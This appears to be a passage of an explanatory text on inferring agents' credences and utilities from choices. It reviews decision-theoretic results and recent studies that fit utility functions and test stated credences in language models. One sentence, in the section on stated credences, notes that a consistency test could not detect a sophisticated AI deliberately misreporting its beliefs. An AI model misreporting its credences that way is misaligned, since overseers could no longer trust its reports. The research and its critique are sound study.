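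If there are at least five outcomes, an agent that satisfies the axioms has a unique credence in each event, and its utilities are unique up to the choice of zero and unit. This is consistent with Shapiro's result that finitely many strict choices never determine a unique credence, because Davidson and Suppes take exact indifference as given, and forced choices can't reveal it. Davidson and Suppes considered writing axioms for the method of bounds instead, but doubted that any finite list of axioms could describe it.

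A finite set of outcomes also limits which credences the agent can have. With N equally spaced outcomes, every credence must have the form m/(m + n), where m and n are whole numbers below N. With six outcomes, an agent can have a credence of 1/4 in one event and 2/5 in another. But if the two events can't both happen, its credence that one of them will happen can't be the sum, 13/20, because no m and n below 6 give that fraction. The axioms therefore guarantee that the agent's credences that an event will and won't happen add up to 1, but not that its credences in any two incompatible events add up to its credence that one of them will happen.

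### Halving the interval

If an agent regards some events as equally likely, an observer can measure its credence in another event without measuring any utilities. Suppose the agent thinks that exactly one of sixteen lottery tickets will win and that each has the same chance. The observer could check this roughly by adding a cent to the prize on one ticket and then on another, as with the dice. The observer then asks the agent to choose between €100 if it rains and €100 if one of a certain number of tickets wins. Each answer determines how many tickets the observer uses in the next choice.

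An agent with a credence of 0.347 in rain would answer as follows:

| Question | Tickets | Agent bets on | Credence in rain is between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | Tickets | 0 and 8/16 |
| 2 | 4 | Rain | 4/16 and 8/16 |
| 3 | 6 | Tickets | 4/16 and 6/16 |
| 4 | 5 | Rain | 5/16 and 6/16 |

Four questions place the credence in an interval 1/16 wide, from 0.3125 to 0.375. To guarantee the same precision with a fixed list of questions, the observer would have to compare rain with every number of tickets from 1 to 15. Each further question halves the interval if the observer also doubles the number of tickets, so ten questions and 1,024 tickets would give a width of about 0.001.

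But the method does not protect against mistakes. Suppose the agent misreads the first question and bets on rain. The observer then asks about 12, 10 and 9 tickets, and the agent correctly prefers the tickets each time. The observer concludes that the agent's credence is between 0.5 and 0.5625, which is too high by at least 0.15. A mistake on the fourth question instead would have given 0.25 to 0.3125, and the true credence is only about 0.035 above that interval. No later answer can reveal the first mistake, because the observer never asks a question whose answer is implied by earlier ones.

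How much this matters depends on the kind of mistake. An agent that hesitates only when two bets are nearly equal will rarely get the first question wrong unless its credence is close to 1/2, and then the final interval won't be far off. Careless slips can happen on any question. If each answer has an independent 10 per cent chance of being wrong, all four are right only 66 per cent of the time. Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer raises this to 89 per cent, but can take up to twelve questions. Repetition doesn't help if the agent makes the same mistake every time.

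### When every fitting preference converges

Halving works well when only one number is unknown. To learn an agent's preferences over a range of options, an observer needs conditions that rule out misleading fits. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* gives conditions under which every preference that fits the answers approaches the agent's own as the number of questions grows.

First, the questions must eventually come arbitrarily close to every option and compare every pair of the options they use. Second, the observer must consider only *locally strict* preferences, meaning that if x is at least as good as y, there are options x' and y', arbitrarily close to x and y respectively, such that x' is strictly better than y'. This condition excludes agents that are indifferent throughout some region of options and ensures that the questions will eventually distinguish any two different candidates.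 Third, the class of candidates must be *closed*, so that a sequence of candidates can't converge to a preference outside the class.

The third condition is easy to overlook. The earlier agent prefers larger numbers between 0 and 1, but a utility function that drops from 1 at 0 to 0 at 0.001 and then rises steadily to 1 at 1 fits all its answers as long as the questions use only numbers from 0.001 upwards. If a later question uses a smaller positive number, we can move the dip closer to 0. Repeating this gives a sequence of locally strict preferences that all rank 0 as high as 1, and so does their limit. The limit isn't locally strict, so a closed class of locally strict preferences can't contain the whole sequence.

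The earlier remedy of requiring the agent to prefer more to less satisfies the second and third conditions. Assuming that the agent maximizes expected utility over lotteries with a fixed list of prizes, and ruling out only total indifference, also satisfies them. Under these assumptions, the observer doesn't need to know in advance which prizes are better.

Chambers and colleagues also consider agents who may not have such a preference. They show that, under similar conditions, either the answers eventually fit no admissible preference, or the preferences that fit them become arbitrarily similar.

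Convergence is still possible when the agent makes mistakes, provided that it picks the better of two options more than half the time. The observer draws the questions at random and chooses the candidate that disagrees with the fewest answers, and doesn't need to know how often the agent errs. But the guaranteed speed can be very slow. For expected utility over lotteries with three prizes, even if the error rate stays well below one half, the upper bound on the number of questions rises by a factor of 65,536 each time we halve the permitted error in the utilities. With the ticket method, halving the interval took only one more question. In practice, far fewer questions than the upper bound may be enough.

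These theorems are about preferences. If several combinations of credence and state-dependent utility produce the same preference, they all remain possible in the limit.

### Which theories an observer can learn

A theory that can fit almost any answers is hard to test and may also predict badly. *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories* (Basu and Echenique, 2020) measures this flexibility by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of questions that the theory can fit however the agent answers them.

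Suppose we know an agent's utilities and there are only two states. The only unknown in expected utility is then the agent's credence in one of the states. For any two questions, at least one pair of strict answers fits no credence. For example, one answer may require a credence above 0.7 and the other a credence below 0.3. With ten states, the answers to any 11 questions could refute expected utility theory, and the number of questions needed grows in proportion to the number of states.

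Choquet expected utility, which lets the weight of two separate events together differ from the sum of their weights, is much more flexible. With ten states, an experimenter would need more than 250 questions to be sure that the battery could refute it, and with 20 states more than 180,000. For maxmin expected utility with three or more states, no number of questions can guarantee that the battery could refute the theory.

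We can see why by drawing the possible credences in three states as points in a triangle. A maxmin agent's credences form a convex region of the triangle, and its choice between a bet and a sure amount reveals whether that region lies entirely on one side of a line. We can mark any number of points on a circle inside the triangle and, for each one, draw a line that separates it from the others. A convex region can include any selection of these points and leave out the rest, so every pattern of answers fits some maxmin agent.

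VC dimension also determines whether an observer can learn to predict an agent. Basu and Echenique call a theory learnable if the observer can say in advance how many random questions will probably be enough to predict most answers to new questions drawn in the same way. That number must work for every agent that fits the theory and every way of drawing the questions. A theory is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and the number of questions needed grows in proportion to that dimension. Expected utility and Choquet expected utility are therefore learnable, but maxmin with three or more states is not. An observer's estimate may still converge to a particular maxmin agent's preferences, but the observer can't say beforehand how many questions will be enough. Capping the number of corners that the agent's set of credences can have would make maxmin learnable.

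All these figures assume that the observer knows the utilities and has to learn only the credences. Learning both would take more questions. An observer who predicts the agent's choices well can still be badly wrong about the agent's credence in an event that few questions involve.

### Reading probabilities from an agent with a known goal

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, avoid the problem of unknown utilities by giving the agent its goal. The agent acts in an environment with finitely many states, always sees which state it is in, and can eventually reach any state from any other. Each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, and the observer wants to recover these probabilities from the agent's choices.

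To find the probability that an action succeeds, the observer tells the agent to achieve either of two goals. For either goal, the agent must try the action n times, returning to the starting state after each attempt. One goal is to succeed at most r times, and the other is to succeed more than r times. The observer can tell from the agent's choices which goal it is pursuing. This resembles a same-prize bet because achieving either goal counts equally.

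An agent that wants to maximize its chance of meeting its goal will aim for more than r successes when r is small, and will switch to aiming for r or fewer once r reaches the median number of successes. If it makes ten attempts and the action works 30 per cent of the time, it will switch at r = 3. The observer can infer from the switch that the action's probability of working is between about 0.26 and 0.355. More attempts give a narrower range.

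The agent doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose that for every goal with at most n steps, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is the true probability and P̂ is the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.3, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the error is at most about 0.07. If the agent achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate, the bound rises to about 0.2, but if it maintains that rate on goals with 10,001 steps, the bound falls to 0.02. For very rare outcomes, the error can still be large compared with the probability.

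This result requires long goals. If an agent cares only about the next state, its choices may place no limit on a transition probability, even when it always acts optimally. To act optimally, it only needs to know which action is best, not how likely that action is to work.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for them. The average error was still low, and it fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

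The theorem lets an observer recover the actual environment's probabilities, because it defines the agent's competence by its actual success. An observer who doesn't know these probabilities can't easily check the agent's competence, since the best possible success rate depends on them. To recover the agent's own probabilities instead, the observer must assume that the agent's choices nearly maximize success according to those probabilities. The same method then recovers them with the same error bound, even if they are wrong.

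## Repeated forced choices put to language models

The methods so far mostly treat an agent's answer as settled. But a language model may choose a concert over a film and then choose the film when an experimenter asks again, reverses the order of the options or changes a few words of the question. An experimenter who repeats every question gets a table of frequencies, such as "concert over film in 15 of 20 trials". To get utilities from the table, we need a theory of why the answers vary, and different theories give different utilities.

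### From frequencies to utilities

A random utility model assumes that each option has a fixed utility v, that chance adds a disturbance ε to it on every trial, and that the agent picks the option with the higher total. The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = P(v(x) + ε(x) > v(y) + ε(y)).

Let d = v(x) − v(y). Under logistic noise, the probability of choosing x is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), so a choice rate of 75 per cent means that d = ln 3, or about 1.10. Under normal noise with a standard deviation of 1 for each option, the probability is Φ(d/√2), where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. The same choice rate means that d is about 0.95.

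Part of this disagreement is only a matter of units. But the ratios between differences, which don't depend on units, disagree as well:

| Choice rate | d, logistic noise | d, normal noise | Multiple of the 75% difference, logistic | Multiple of the 75% difference, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.81 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 3.29 | 4.2 | 3.4 |

If a model picks the concert over the film 75 per cent of the time and the film over a dental appointment 99 per cent of the time, the second preference is 4.2 times as strong as the first if the noise in its choices is logistic, and 3.4 times as strong if the noise is normal. Further choices can in principle tell the two theories apart, but it takes many of them because the predictions are so close. If A beats B 75 per cent of the time and B beats C 75 per cent of the time, logistic noise predicts that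 A will beat C 90 per cent of the time, and normal noise predicts 91 per cent.

The order of the options is more robust. If the disturbances have the same distribution for every option, the option the agent picks more than half the time has the higher v, whatever that distribution is. This can fail if the disturbances are distributed differently for different options. Suppose A always has utility 1, while B has utility 0 on six trials out of ten and 5 on the other four. The agent picks A 60 per cent of the time, although B's average utility is 2.

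Small samples add uncertainty. If the model picks the concert 15 times out of 20, the result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 53 to 89 per cent, which puts d between 0.1 and 2.1 under logistic noise. If it picks the concert all 20 times, the sample sets no upper limit on d.

In a language model, part of the noise has a known form. The model computes a score for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, and the software then draws one at random, favouring high scores. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) proves that this draw is exactly a random utility model with logistic noise, in which the scores take the place of utilities. A setting called temperature controls how noisy the draw is. If the score for answering "A" is 1.10 higher than the score for "B", the model picks A over B 75 per cent of the time at temperature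 1, 90 per cent at 0.5, 63 per cent at 2, and always at 0. The experimenter can therefore change the frequencies without changing the model. Knowing the form of the noise doesn't establish that the scores measure utility. Buchanan and Foster have to assume that a difference in scores is proportional to a difference in utility, by the same factor for every question.

### A utility for each of five hundred outcomes

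In the best-known study of this kind, *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote about 500 short descriptions of outcomes, including receiving a kayak, a 10 per cent fall in global poverty and a devastating asteroid impact (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar count 510 in *Incoherent Values?*, 2026). They showed these in pairs to 23 language models and asked, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The models had to reply with only "A" or "B".

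The researchers asked about roughly 9,000 of the about 125,000 possible pairs of 500 outcomes. After a first random batch, they favoured pairs with close estimated utilities and outcomes that they had not yet compared often. They asked each question ten times in each order. They then fitted a random utility model with normal noise, in which each outcome has its own average utility and amount of noise. Letting the noise vary between outcomes makes strengths of preference still harder to determine. A choice rate of 75 per cent corresponds to a difference in average utility of 0.95 if both outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, but of 2.13 if one of them has a standard deviation of 3.

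To test the fit, Mazeika and colleagues used the fitted utilities to predict the model's majority choice in pairs left out of the fitting. The predictions were correct for 92.0 per cent of these pairs for GPT-4o, and for 50.3 per cent for a simulated model that answered at random. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with 25 per cent for an agent that tosses a coin. These results are good evidence that the larger models' choices follow something close to a single ranking.

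Mazeika and colleagues also conclude that coherence emerges with scale. They measured scale by capability rather than model size, using each model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and found a correlation of 0.76 between that score and the accuracy of the fitted utilities. Some of the trend may come from how well models handle the question format. A weak model that always answers "A" will choose each outcome half the time once the researchers combine the two orders of the options, so its choices contain no ranking to predict.

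Several of their other findings depend on more than the ranking. For example, they asked models about lotteries such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and compared each lottery's fitted utility with the average of its prizes' utilities. The gap was smaller in more capable models. This comparison uses differences in utility, so it assumes normally distributed noise. Gambles could instead be used to measure strength of preference without that assumption, as Davidson and colleagues did.

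An exchange rate between outcomes depends on the ranking alone if the observer finds the point of indifference directly. But Mazeika and colleagues calculated their rates from curves they fitted to the utilities. A different theory of noise could change those curves, and with them the widely quoted estimate that GPT-4o would trade about ten Christian lives for the life of one atheist.

### When the answer is always "A"

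In one of Mazeika and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o chose between receiving $3,000 and receiving a car. It answered "A" in both orders of the options, so it picked the money once and the car once. When they raised the sum to $10,000, it picked the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it picked the car in both. They interpret "always A" as the model's way of expressing indifference when it has to choose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B" in such cases. The fitted utilities predicted choices better when they averaged over both orders, which they take as strong evidence for this interpretation.

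The example shows that the model's preference between $3,000 and the car is weak compared with its preferences in the other two questions, but the model needn't be indifferent. Suppose that being listed first adds 2 to an option's score, and that the model's preference for the car adds 1 to the car's score. If the car comes first, "A" leads by 3, and if the money comes first, "A" leads by 1. At temperature 0 the model always answers "A", so averaging over the two orders gives the car 50 per cent and hides the preference. At temperature 1 the model picks the car 95 per cent of the time when the car comes first and 27 per cent when it comes second, an average of 61 per cent. Without the effect of position, it would have picked the car 73 per cent of the time. Averaging the frequencies therefore keeps the order of preference but understates its strength. If we can see the scores, half the difference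 between the two leads, (3 − 1)/2 = 1, gives the preference exactly.

Mazeika and colleagues tested other changes on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the request, replaced "A" and "B" with other labels, and placed the questions inside long programming tasks. The average utilities from different versions were highly correlated, so the broad ranking is unlikely to depend on one wording. But when outcomes range from an asteroid impact to a gift of $500,000, the correlation can be high even if many outcomes of similar value switch ranks.

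### One hundred ladders

Ajayi and colleagues looked for changes of that kind. They argue that if a model prefers an outcome to some alternative, it should also prefer an improved version of that outcome to the same alternative. They took outcomes from Mazeika's list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each. GPT-5.5 then checked whether each seven-step "ladder" was clearly ordered, and 100 of the 146 passed.

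The researchers compared every step of each ladder with the same 30 statements from other categories, asking each question ten times in each order. Each pairing of a ladder with a comparison statement gives a curve of seven choice rates, for a total of 3,000 curves per model. A curve passes if the rate never falls from one step to the next. Rates of 10, 20, 35, 50, 65, 75 and 90 per cent pass, but the curve would fail if the fifth rate were 48 per cent, because the fourth is 50.

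Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5 per cent of curves passed. This table gives the results for the six models tested both with and without reasoning before the answer. The last two columns show how often a statistical test found that a curve tended to rise.

| Model | Never falls, no reasoning | Never falls, reasoning | Tends to rise, no reasoning | Tends to rise, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
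| GPT-5.4 nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence doesn't grow with scale, since GPT-5.4 mini did better than the full GPT-5.4. They also conclude that reasoning helps more than scale does, but reasoning made a large difference only in the GPT-5.4 family, and GLM-4.5 did worse with it.

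When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they picked the better one about 97 per cent of the time, so disagreement about the order of the steps didn't cause their failures. If a model picks step 5 over step 4, step 4 over some other statement, and that statement over step 5, its choices form a cycle and no utility function fits them.

Sampling noise alone can make a model fail such a strict test. Suppose the rates in the passing curve above, which run from 10 to 90 per cent, are a model's true probabilities of choosing each step. If the model answered each question in 20 independent trials, all seven observed rates would be in the right order only about 40 per cent of the time, so a perfectly well-ordered random utility model could have scored 40 per cent on such curves. With 100 trials per question, the curve would pass about nine times in ten.

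But Ajayi and colleagues set the temperature to 0, so a model should nearly always give the same answer to the same prompt, and random sampling explains few of the failures. The 20 trials also provide little more information than two, one in each order, and most rates should be close to 0, 50 or 100 per cent. The researchers remark that the models committed decisively on individual trials. At temperature 0, though, a model repeats its answer even if that answer scores only slightly higher than the other, so consistency isn't evidence of a strong preference. Small effects of wording can decide such a close choice, and repeating the same prompt doesn't average them out. The test for a rising trend treats the repeated answers as independent observations, so it overstates the evidence. Ajayi and colleagues also define a check on sampling noise that simulates new trials from the observed rates,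 but they don't report its results.

An agent with no preferences among the outcomes can also pass the strict test. A flat curve never falls, so a program that always answered "A" would choose every step half the time and score 100 per cent. An agent that tossed a coin for every answer would also have no preferences, but it would pass only about 0.2 per cent of the time. With reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score of all for curves that never fall but the lowest for curves that rise, and its average curves were notably flat. A flat curve can be coherent, because an agent may prefer even the worst version of a peace treaty to a coffee mug, but a reversal is unlikely to appear in such comparisons. Reasoning reduced the share of curves with a rising trend in all six models, so some of its apparent benefit may come from flatter curves.

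Scores also varied by topic. Without reasoning, models averaged 68 per cent on ladders about life and species, but about 40 per cent on religion and personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training data. These averages come from four ladders about life and species, three about personal freedom and one about religion, too few to separate the effect of a topic from that of a particular ladder.

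The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. If a utility function predicts 92 per cent of choices, and its errors are independent, it predicts all seven choices on a ladder correctly only 56 per cent of the time. A model's choices can mostly follow a broad ranking and still often reverse between similar outcomes. But Ajayi's results count against the stronger claim that more capable models are always more coherent.

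### Reading the scores directly

Buchanan and Foster avoided some of these problems by looking at the models' scores for each possible answer. They gave 12 models choices between investment portfolios, each described by an expected return and a standard deviation (a measure of risk), and required a one-token answer. For seven models with publicly available weights, they recorded the exact scores for "A" and "B". For the other five, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, they used repeated answers or the probabilities the provider reported.

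The rankings were mostly stable. After a correction for position, every model always favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk than the alternative. When a model preferred one portfolio to a second and the second to a third, it nearly always preferred the first to the third. The share of cases in which it did so ranged from 85.7 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 100 per cent for four other models.

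The strengths of preference were much less stable. When "A" and "B" described the same portfolio, most models strongly favoured one label. On Buchanan and Foster's index, where 1 means equal treatment, Qwen 3 14B averaged 0.001. On a single question, an index of 0.001 would mean that the model was about 2,000 times as likely to choose one label as the other. In their breakdown for the seven open models, position also decided 14 per cent of the choices that traded return against risk and 42 per cent of those between portfolios that the model valued about equally, though none of those in which one portfolio was better in both respects. This contradicts their claim that the bias appears only when the portfolios are identical and so has no economic cost.

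They also added a third portfolio, C, that was worse than both A and B. If utilities are fixed and the noise is logistic, adding C can't change the odds between A and B. For example, if a model picks A 75 per cent of the time and B 25 per cent, and then picks C 4 per cent of the time once it is added, it should pick A 72 per cent of the time and B 24 per cent, which keeps the odds at 3 to 1. The odds changed in every model. The average index, again with 1 as the ideal, ranged from 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B. On a single question, an index of 0.920 means that the odds changed by a factor of about 1.2, and 0.122 means that they changed by a factor of about 15. Random variation between answers could lower the index for the models without exact scores, but both of these extremes come from exact scores. An irrelevant option therefore changes the odds from which we would like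 to infer a difference in utility.

To summarize each model's attitude to risk, Buchanan and Foster fitted the utility

V = μ − β(μ² + σ²),

where μ is the expected return in per cent, σ is the standard deviation and a higher β means more aversion to risk. All 12 models were risk averse, with β between 0.003 and 0.011. Consider a portfolio with a return of 10 per cent and a standard deviation of 30 per cent, and another with 15 and 45 per cent. The formula favours the riskier one if β is below 5/1,250 = 0.004. Qwen 3 14B, at 0.0033, should therefore choose it, and Ministral 3 8B, at 0.0114, should choose the safer one.

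These estimates depend on the wording too. When the researchers presented the same figures in a more compact layout, Ministral's β fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002. At the lower value, Llama should pick the riskier portfolio in our example, so a change of layout can reverse a ranking as well as alter its strength. For Llama, the layout mattered more than the differences between the 12 models. Other models' estimates varied less. Gemma 4 31B's, for example, stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050 in all three wordings the researchers tried.

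Letting a model explain its reasoning didn't remove the effect of position, and in four small models it made the effect larger. In Llama 3.1 8B's scores, for example, the effect rose from 0.17 to 2.63. Ajayi found that reasoning often raises the share of curves that never fall, but the two results are compatible because a model that answers by position alone would get a perfect score on that measure.

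Buchanan and Foster also trained Llama 3.1 8B to have a chosen attitude to risk. For targets of 0.0001 and 0.0045, their method recovered 0.00009 and 0.00456 from the model's answers to questions it hadn't seen in training. The method therefore works when the model has a utility of the assumed form. The same training made the model treat identical portfolios almost equally, so the format doesn't make the effect of position unavoidable.

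### Choosing between descriptions

In all three studies, the model's choice doesn't bring about the outcome it picks. The students who bet on ZOJ and ZEJ, by contrast, were gambling with their own pay. Mazeika and colleagues therefore say their method measures stated preferences, meaning that the experimenter asks the agent what it prefers instead of observing what it does to get what it prefers.

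In Savage's terms, the only acts available to the model are writing "A" and writing "B", and neither leads to the outcome printed beside it. A utility function that fits the record may describe which answers the model tends to give to such questions, for example because training rewarded answers that people found sensible. To conclude that the model wants the outcomes themselves, we must also assume that it would choose the same way if its answer brought them about, and asking more hypothetical questions cannot test that assumption.

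Close choices are also weaker evidence when nothing is at stake. An agent that will receive what it picks has a reason to attend to a small difference in value. If its answer has no consequences, it loses nothing by always answering "A". Reversals on Ajayi's ladders could therefore come from unstable preferences or from an answering habit that would disappear if the choice mattered.

The wording of the questions also makes the answers depend on the model's beliefs. Mazeika and colleagues describe each outcome as an observation about the world, and acknowledge that models may assume different starting points. A model that believed cancer had already been cured might see little value in the observation that "cancer has been cured". As in Jeffrey's theory, the model ranks pieces of news, whose value depends on what it already believes. A low utility for a cure may therefore reflect a belief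 that one already exists rather than indifference to the sick.

Some evidence connects the fitted utilities with other behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, and checked whether they named the option with the highest fitted utility. More capable models named it more often, and Llama 3.1 8B did so 36.6 per cent of the time. This suggests that the utilities aren't just a product of the two-option format, but the models still only had to name an option.

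How much the missing stakes matter depends on what the observer wants to know. If an investor plans to ask a model which portfolio to buy and follow its answer, Buchanan and Foster's experiment provides direct evidence about the advice the investor will get, as long as the wording and layout stay the same. It provides weaker evidence about what the model would do if it managed an account itself over many steps. An experimenter could also carry out some of the choices on Mazeika's list. If a model prefers writing an essay on Hume to making an infographic about the history of mathematics, the experimenter could have it do whichever task it chooses and see whether it still chooses the essay.

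## Whether one credence explains a language model's decisions

In the previous section's forced choices, models picked which outcomes they preferred, so those choices could reveal at most their utilities. To find out whether a model also acts on a credence, an experimenter needs decisions in which the best option depends on an uncertain fact, such as whether a patient is ill. Andrews proposes looking for a credence using only a model's purchases. It is simpler to ask the model how likely the illness is, and then check whether its answer could be the credence behind its decisions.

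### A near-rational agent with unknown utilities

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, devised a check that doesn't require knowing the model's utilities. They describe a patient to a model and ask for the probability of illness. They ask for a diagnosis of the same patient in a separate conversation, so that the model can't adjust its diagnosis to match its estimate. Unlike the model, the experimenters know whether the patient is ill.

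The check doesn't require the model to maximize expected utility exactly. It asks whether a *perturbed utility maximizer* could have made the decisions. Such an agent chooses a probability for each action. If its credence gives action a an expected utility of vₐ, it picks the probabilities qₐ that maximize

Σₐ qₐ · vₐ − C(q),

where C is a strictly convex function that can, for example, penalize departures from a default habit. One choice of C gives the logistic noise described earlier, and every random utility model fits some C.

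The agent's utility can depend on its action and on whether the patient is ill, but not on the rest of the evidence. Without this restriction, we could assign any model a utility that is highest for whichever diagnosis it gave each patient, which would fit every possible record with any credence. A model that diagnoses heart disease more often in patients over 70 may assign them a higher probability of having it, or may assign a higher utility to diagnosing it in older people. We can't tell which from the decisions alone, but the restriction rules out the second explanation. Yamin and colleagues count any part of the decisions that tracks the illness as part of the credence.

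### Two conditions on the stated credence

If an agent acts on its stated credence, it has the same choice probabilities for any two patients it assigns the same credence, however much they differ otherwise. Chance then determines which action it takes, so the action carries no further information about who is ill. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 30 per cent chance of illness and diagnoses 40 of them as ill. If 20 of those 40 are ill, but only 10 of the other 60, the decisions contain information that the stated credence leaves out, and no perturbed utility maximizer with that credence could have made them. A model could still pass this test with an inaccurate credence. If 60 of the 100 patients were ill, for example, it could pass as long as illness was equally common among those it diagnosed and those it didn't.

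The second condition is *cyclic monotonicity*, which requires choice probabilities to shift systematically with the credence. Let q be the agent's choice probabilities at credence p, and q′ its choice probabilities at a higher credence p′. Let v and v′ be the corresponding lists of expected utilities. Since the agent could have used either set of probabilities at either credence,

q · v − C(q) ≥ q′ · v − C(q′) and q′ · v′ − C(q′) ≥ q · v′ − C(q).

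If we add these inequalities, C cancels and (q′ − q) · (v′ − v) ≥ 0 remains. The same argument for cycles of any length gives the general condition.

With only two states, the condition is simpler. Let dₐ be the utility of action a if the patient is ill minus its utility if the patient is healthy. Raising the credence from p to p′ raises the expected utility of action a by (p′ − p) · dₐ, so the average Σₐ qₐ · dₐ can't fall as the credence rises. For example, d might be 0 for diagnosing "healthy", 0.4 for deferring and 1 for diagnosing "ill". As the credence rises, the agent may then defer more often at first and less often later, when it starts to diagnose illness instead.

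The experimenter doesn't know the values of d, so she checks whether any values would explain the model's decisions. If there are two actions, no utilities can explain a model that diagnoses illness in 20 per cent of patients at low credences, 60 per cent at middling ones and 20 per cent at high ones. A model that diagnoses illness less often as its credence rises passes the check, because its utilities might favour wrong diagnoses.

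Yamin and colleagues prove that these two conditions capture everything such a record can show. If both hold, some agent that really has the stated credence would produce the same record. (For this direction, C must be convex but not necessarily strictly convex.)

This proof also shows that when there are two states, both conditions depend only on how the stated credences order the patients. If a model that states credences of 10, 20 and 30 per cent passes, so would one that stated 50, 80 and 95 per cent for the same patients and made the same decisions. Reversing the order makes no difference either, and a model that gives every patient the same diagnosis passes with any credences. The test can therefore exclude credences that group or order the patients wrongly, but not credences that are only too high or too low. Yamin and colleagues add that the test wouldn't detect deliberate misreporting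 by a sufficiently sophisticated agent.

### Four medical settings

The researchers tested GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. Two of the four settings used real records, one on structural heart disease and one on diabetes. The other two used networks of probabilities that an expert in children's medicine built for fever and for crying in infants. In each setting, the models assessed 200 cases five times and could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

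All 16 combinations of model and setting failed the first condition in a statistical test. To measure how much information the stated credence left out, the researchers used that credence alone to predict who was ill, and then used the credence and the decision together. This table shows the percentage by which adding the decision reduced the squared error of the predictions. A negative number means the error increased.

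| Model | Heart disease | Crying | Fever | Diabetes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 10 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 22 | −3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15 | 11 | 5 | 30 | 15 |

Yamin and colleagues describe the discrepancies as small for the strongest models. This description is fair on average, but not for heart disease, where every model's decisions contained a good deal of information that its estimates lacked.

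The models did better on the second condition. The researchers sorted the stated credences into five groups and looked for values of d that would make the average rise from each group to the next. Nine of the 16 combinations clearly passed, and six were compatible with an average that never falls. Only Llama on fever clearly failed, and by a small margin.

Recalibrating the estimates to match the true rates of illness didn't remove the failures of the first condition. A one-to-one recalibration can't remove them, because it leaves the same patients grouped together. The method used also merges some groups, and the measured dependence rose in 15 of the 16 combinations.

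A model can fail the first condition even if it always acts on a single credence, because its stated estimates may be noisy. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.2 in illness for half the patients and 0.6 for the rest, both accurate, and diagnoses illness only in the second group. If it sometimes says "0.4" for patients in either group, 60 per cent of the diagnosed patients with that estimate will be ill, but only 20 per cent of the others. When GPT-5 with high reasoning assessed the same patient repeatedly, its estimates varied substantially, with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. The failures therefore show that a single stated estimate doesn't capture everything the decisions depend on, but some unstated credence still might.

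### One hidden credence behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, look for an unstated credence of this kind. They treat each answer as a noisy sign of a hidden number z between 0 and 1, and test whether the z they infer from some answers predicts the others.

Nine language models each assessed 500 cases in each of three domains. They judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the hidden-role game Werewolf was a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average outcome. For each case, a model answered 16 questions in separate conversations. Three asked how likely the event was, with the answer given as a number, as one of five ranges, or on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient.

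Twelve of the decisions came with instructions about when to act, in three framings. For instance, these instructions all imply that the model should screen a patient if the chance of disease is above 20 per cent:

- Screen if the probability is at least 20 per cent.
- Missing a case costs four times as much as an unnecessary screening.
- A bet gains four points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise.

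Smolin and Wilder assume that, once we know z, the 16 answers are independent of each other. For each decision j, they fit the formula

log odds of acting = αⱼ + βⱼ · log(z/(1 − z)),

with βⱼ above zero, so a higher credence always makes action more likely. They leave αⱼ and βⱼ free, so this formula doesn't assume that the model follows the instructed costs. After fitting it on one set of cases, they took new cases, inferred z from the three probability answers and predicted the 13 decisions. They also did the reverse.

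Accuracy here is how often the prediction ranked two cases in the right order, and guessing would score 0.5. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained 60 to 90 per cent of the variance in those models' answers. Accuracy generally rose with capability and was much lower for weak models. For the best models, the single numerical estimate had more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the answers together, so the noise in one estimate had little effect on the predictions.

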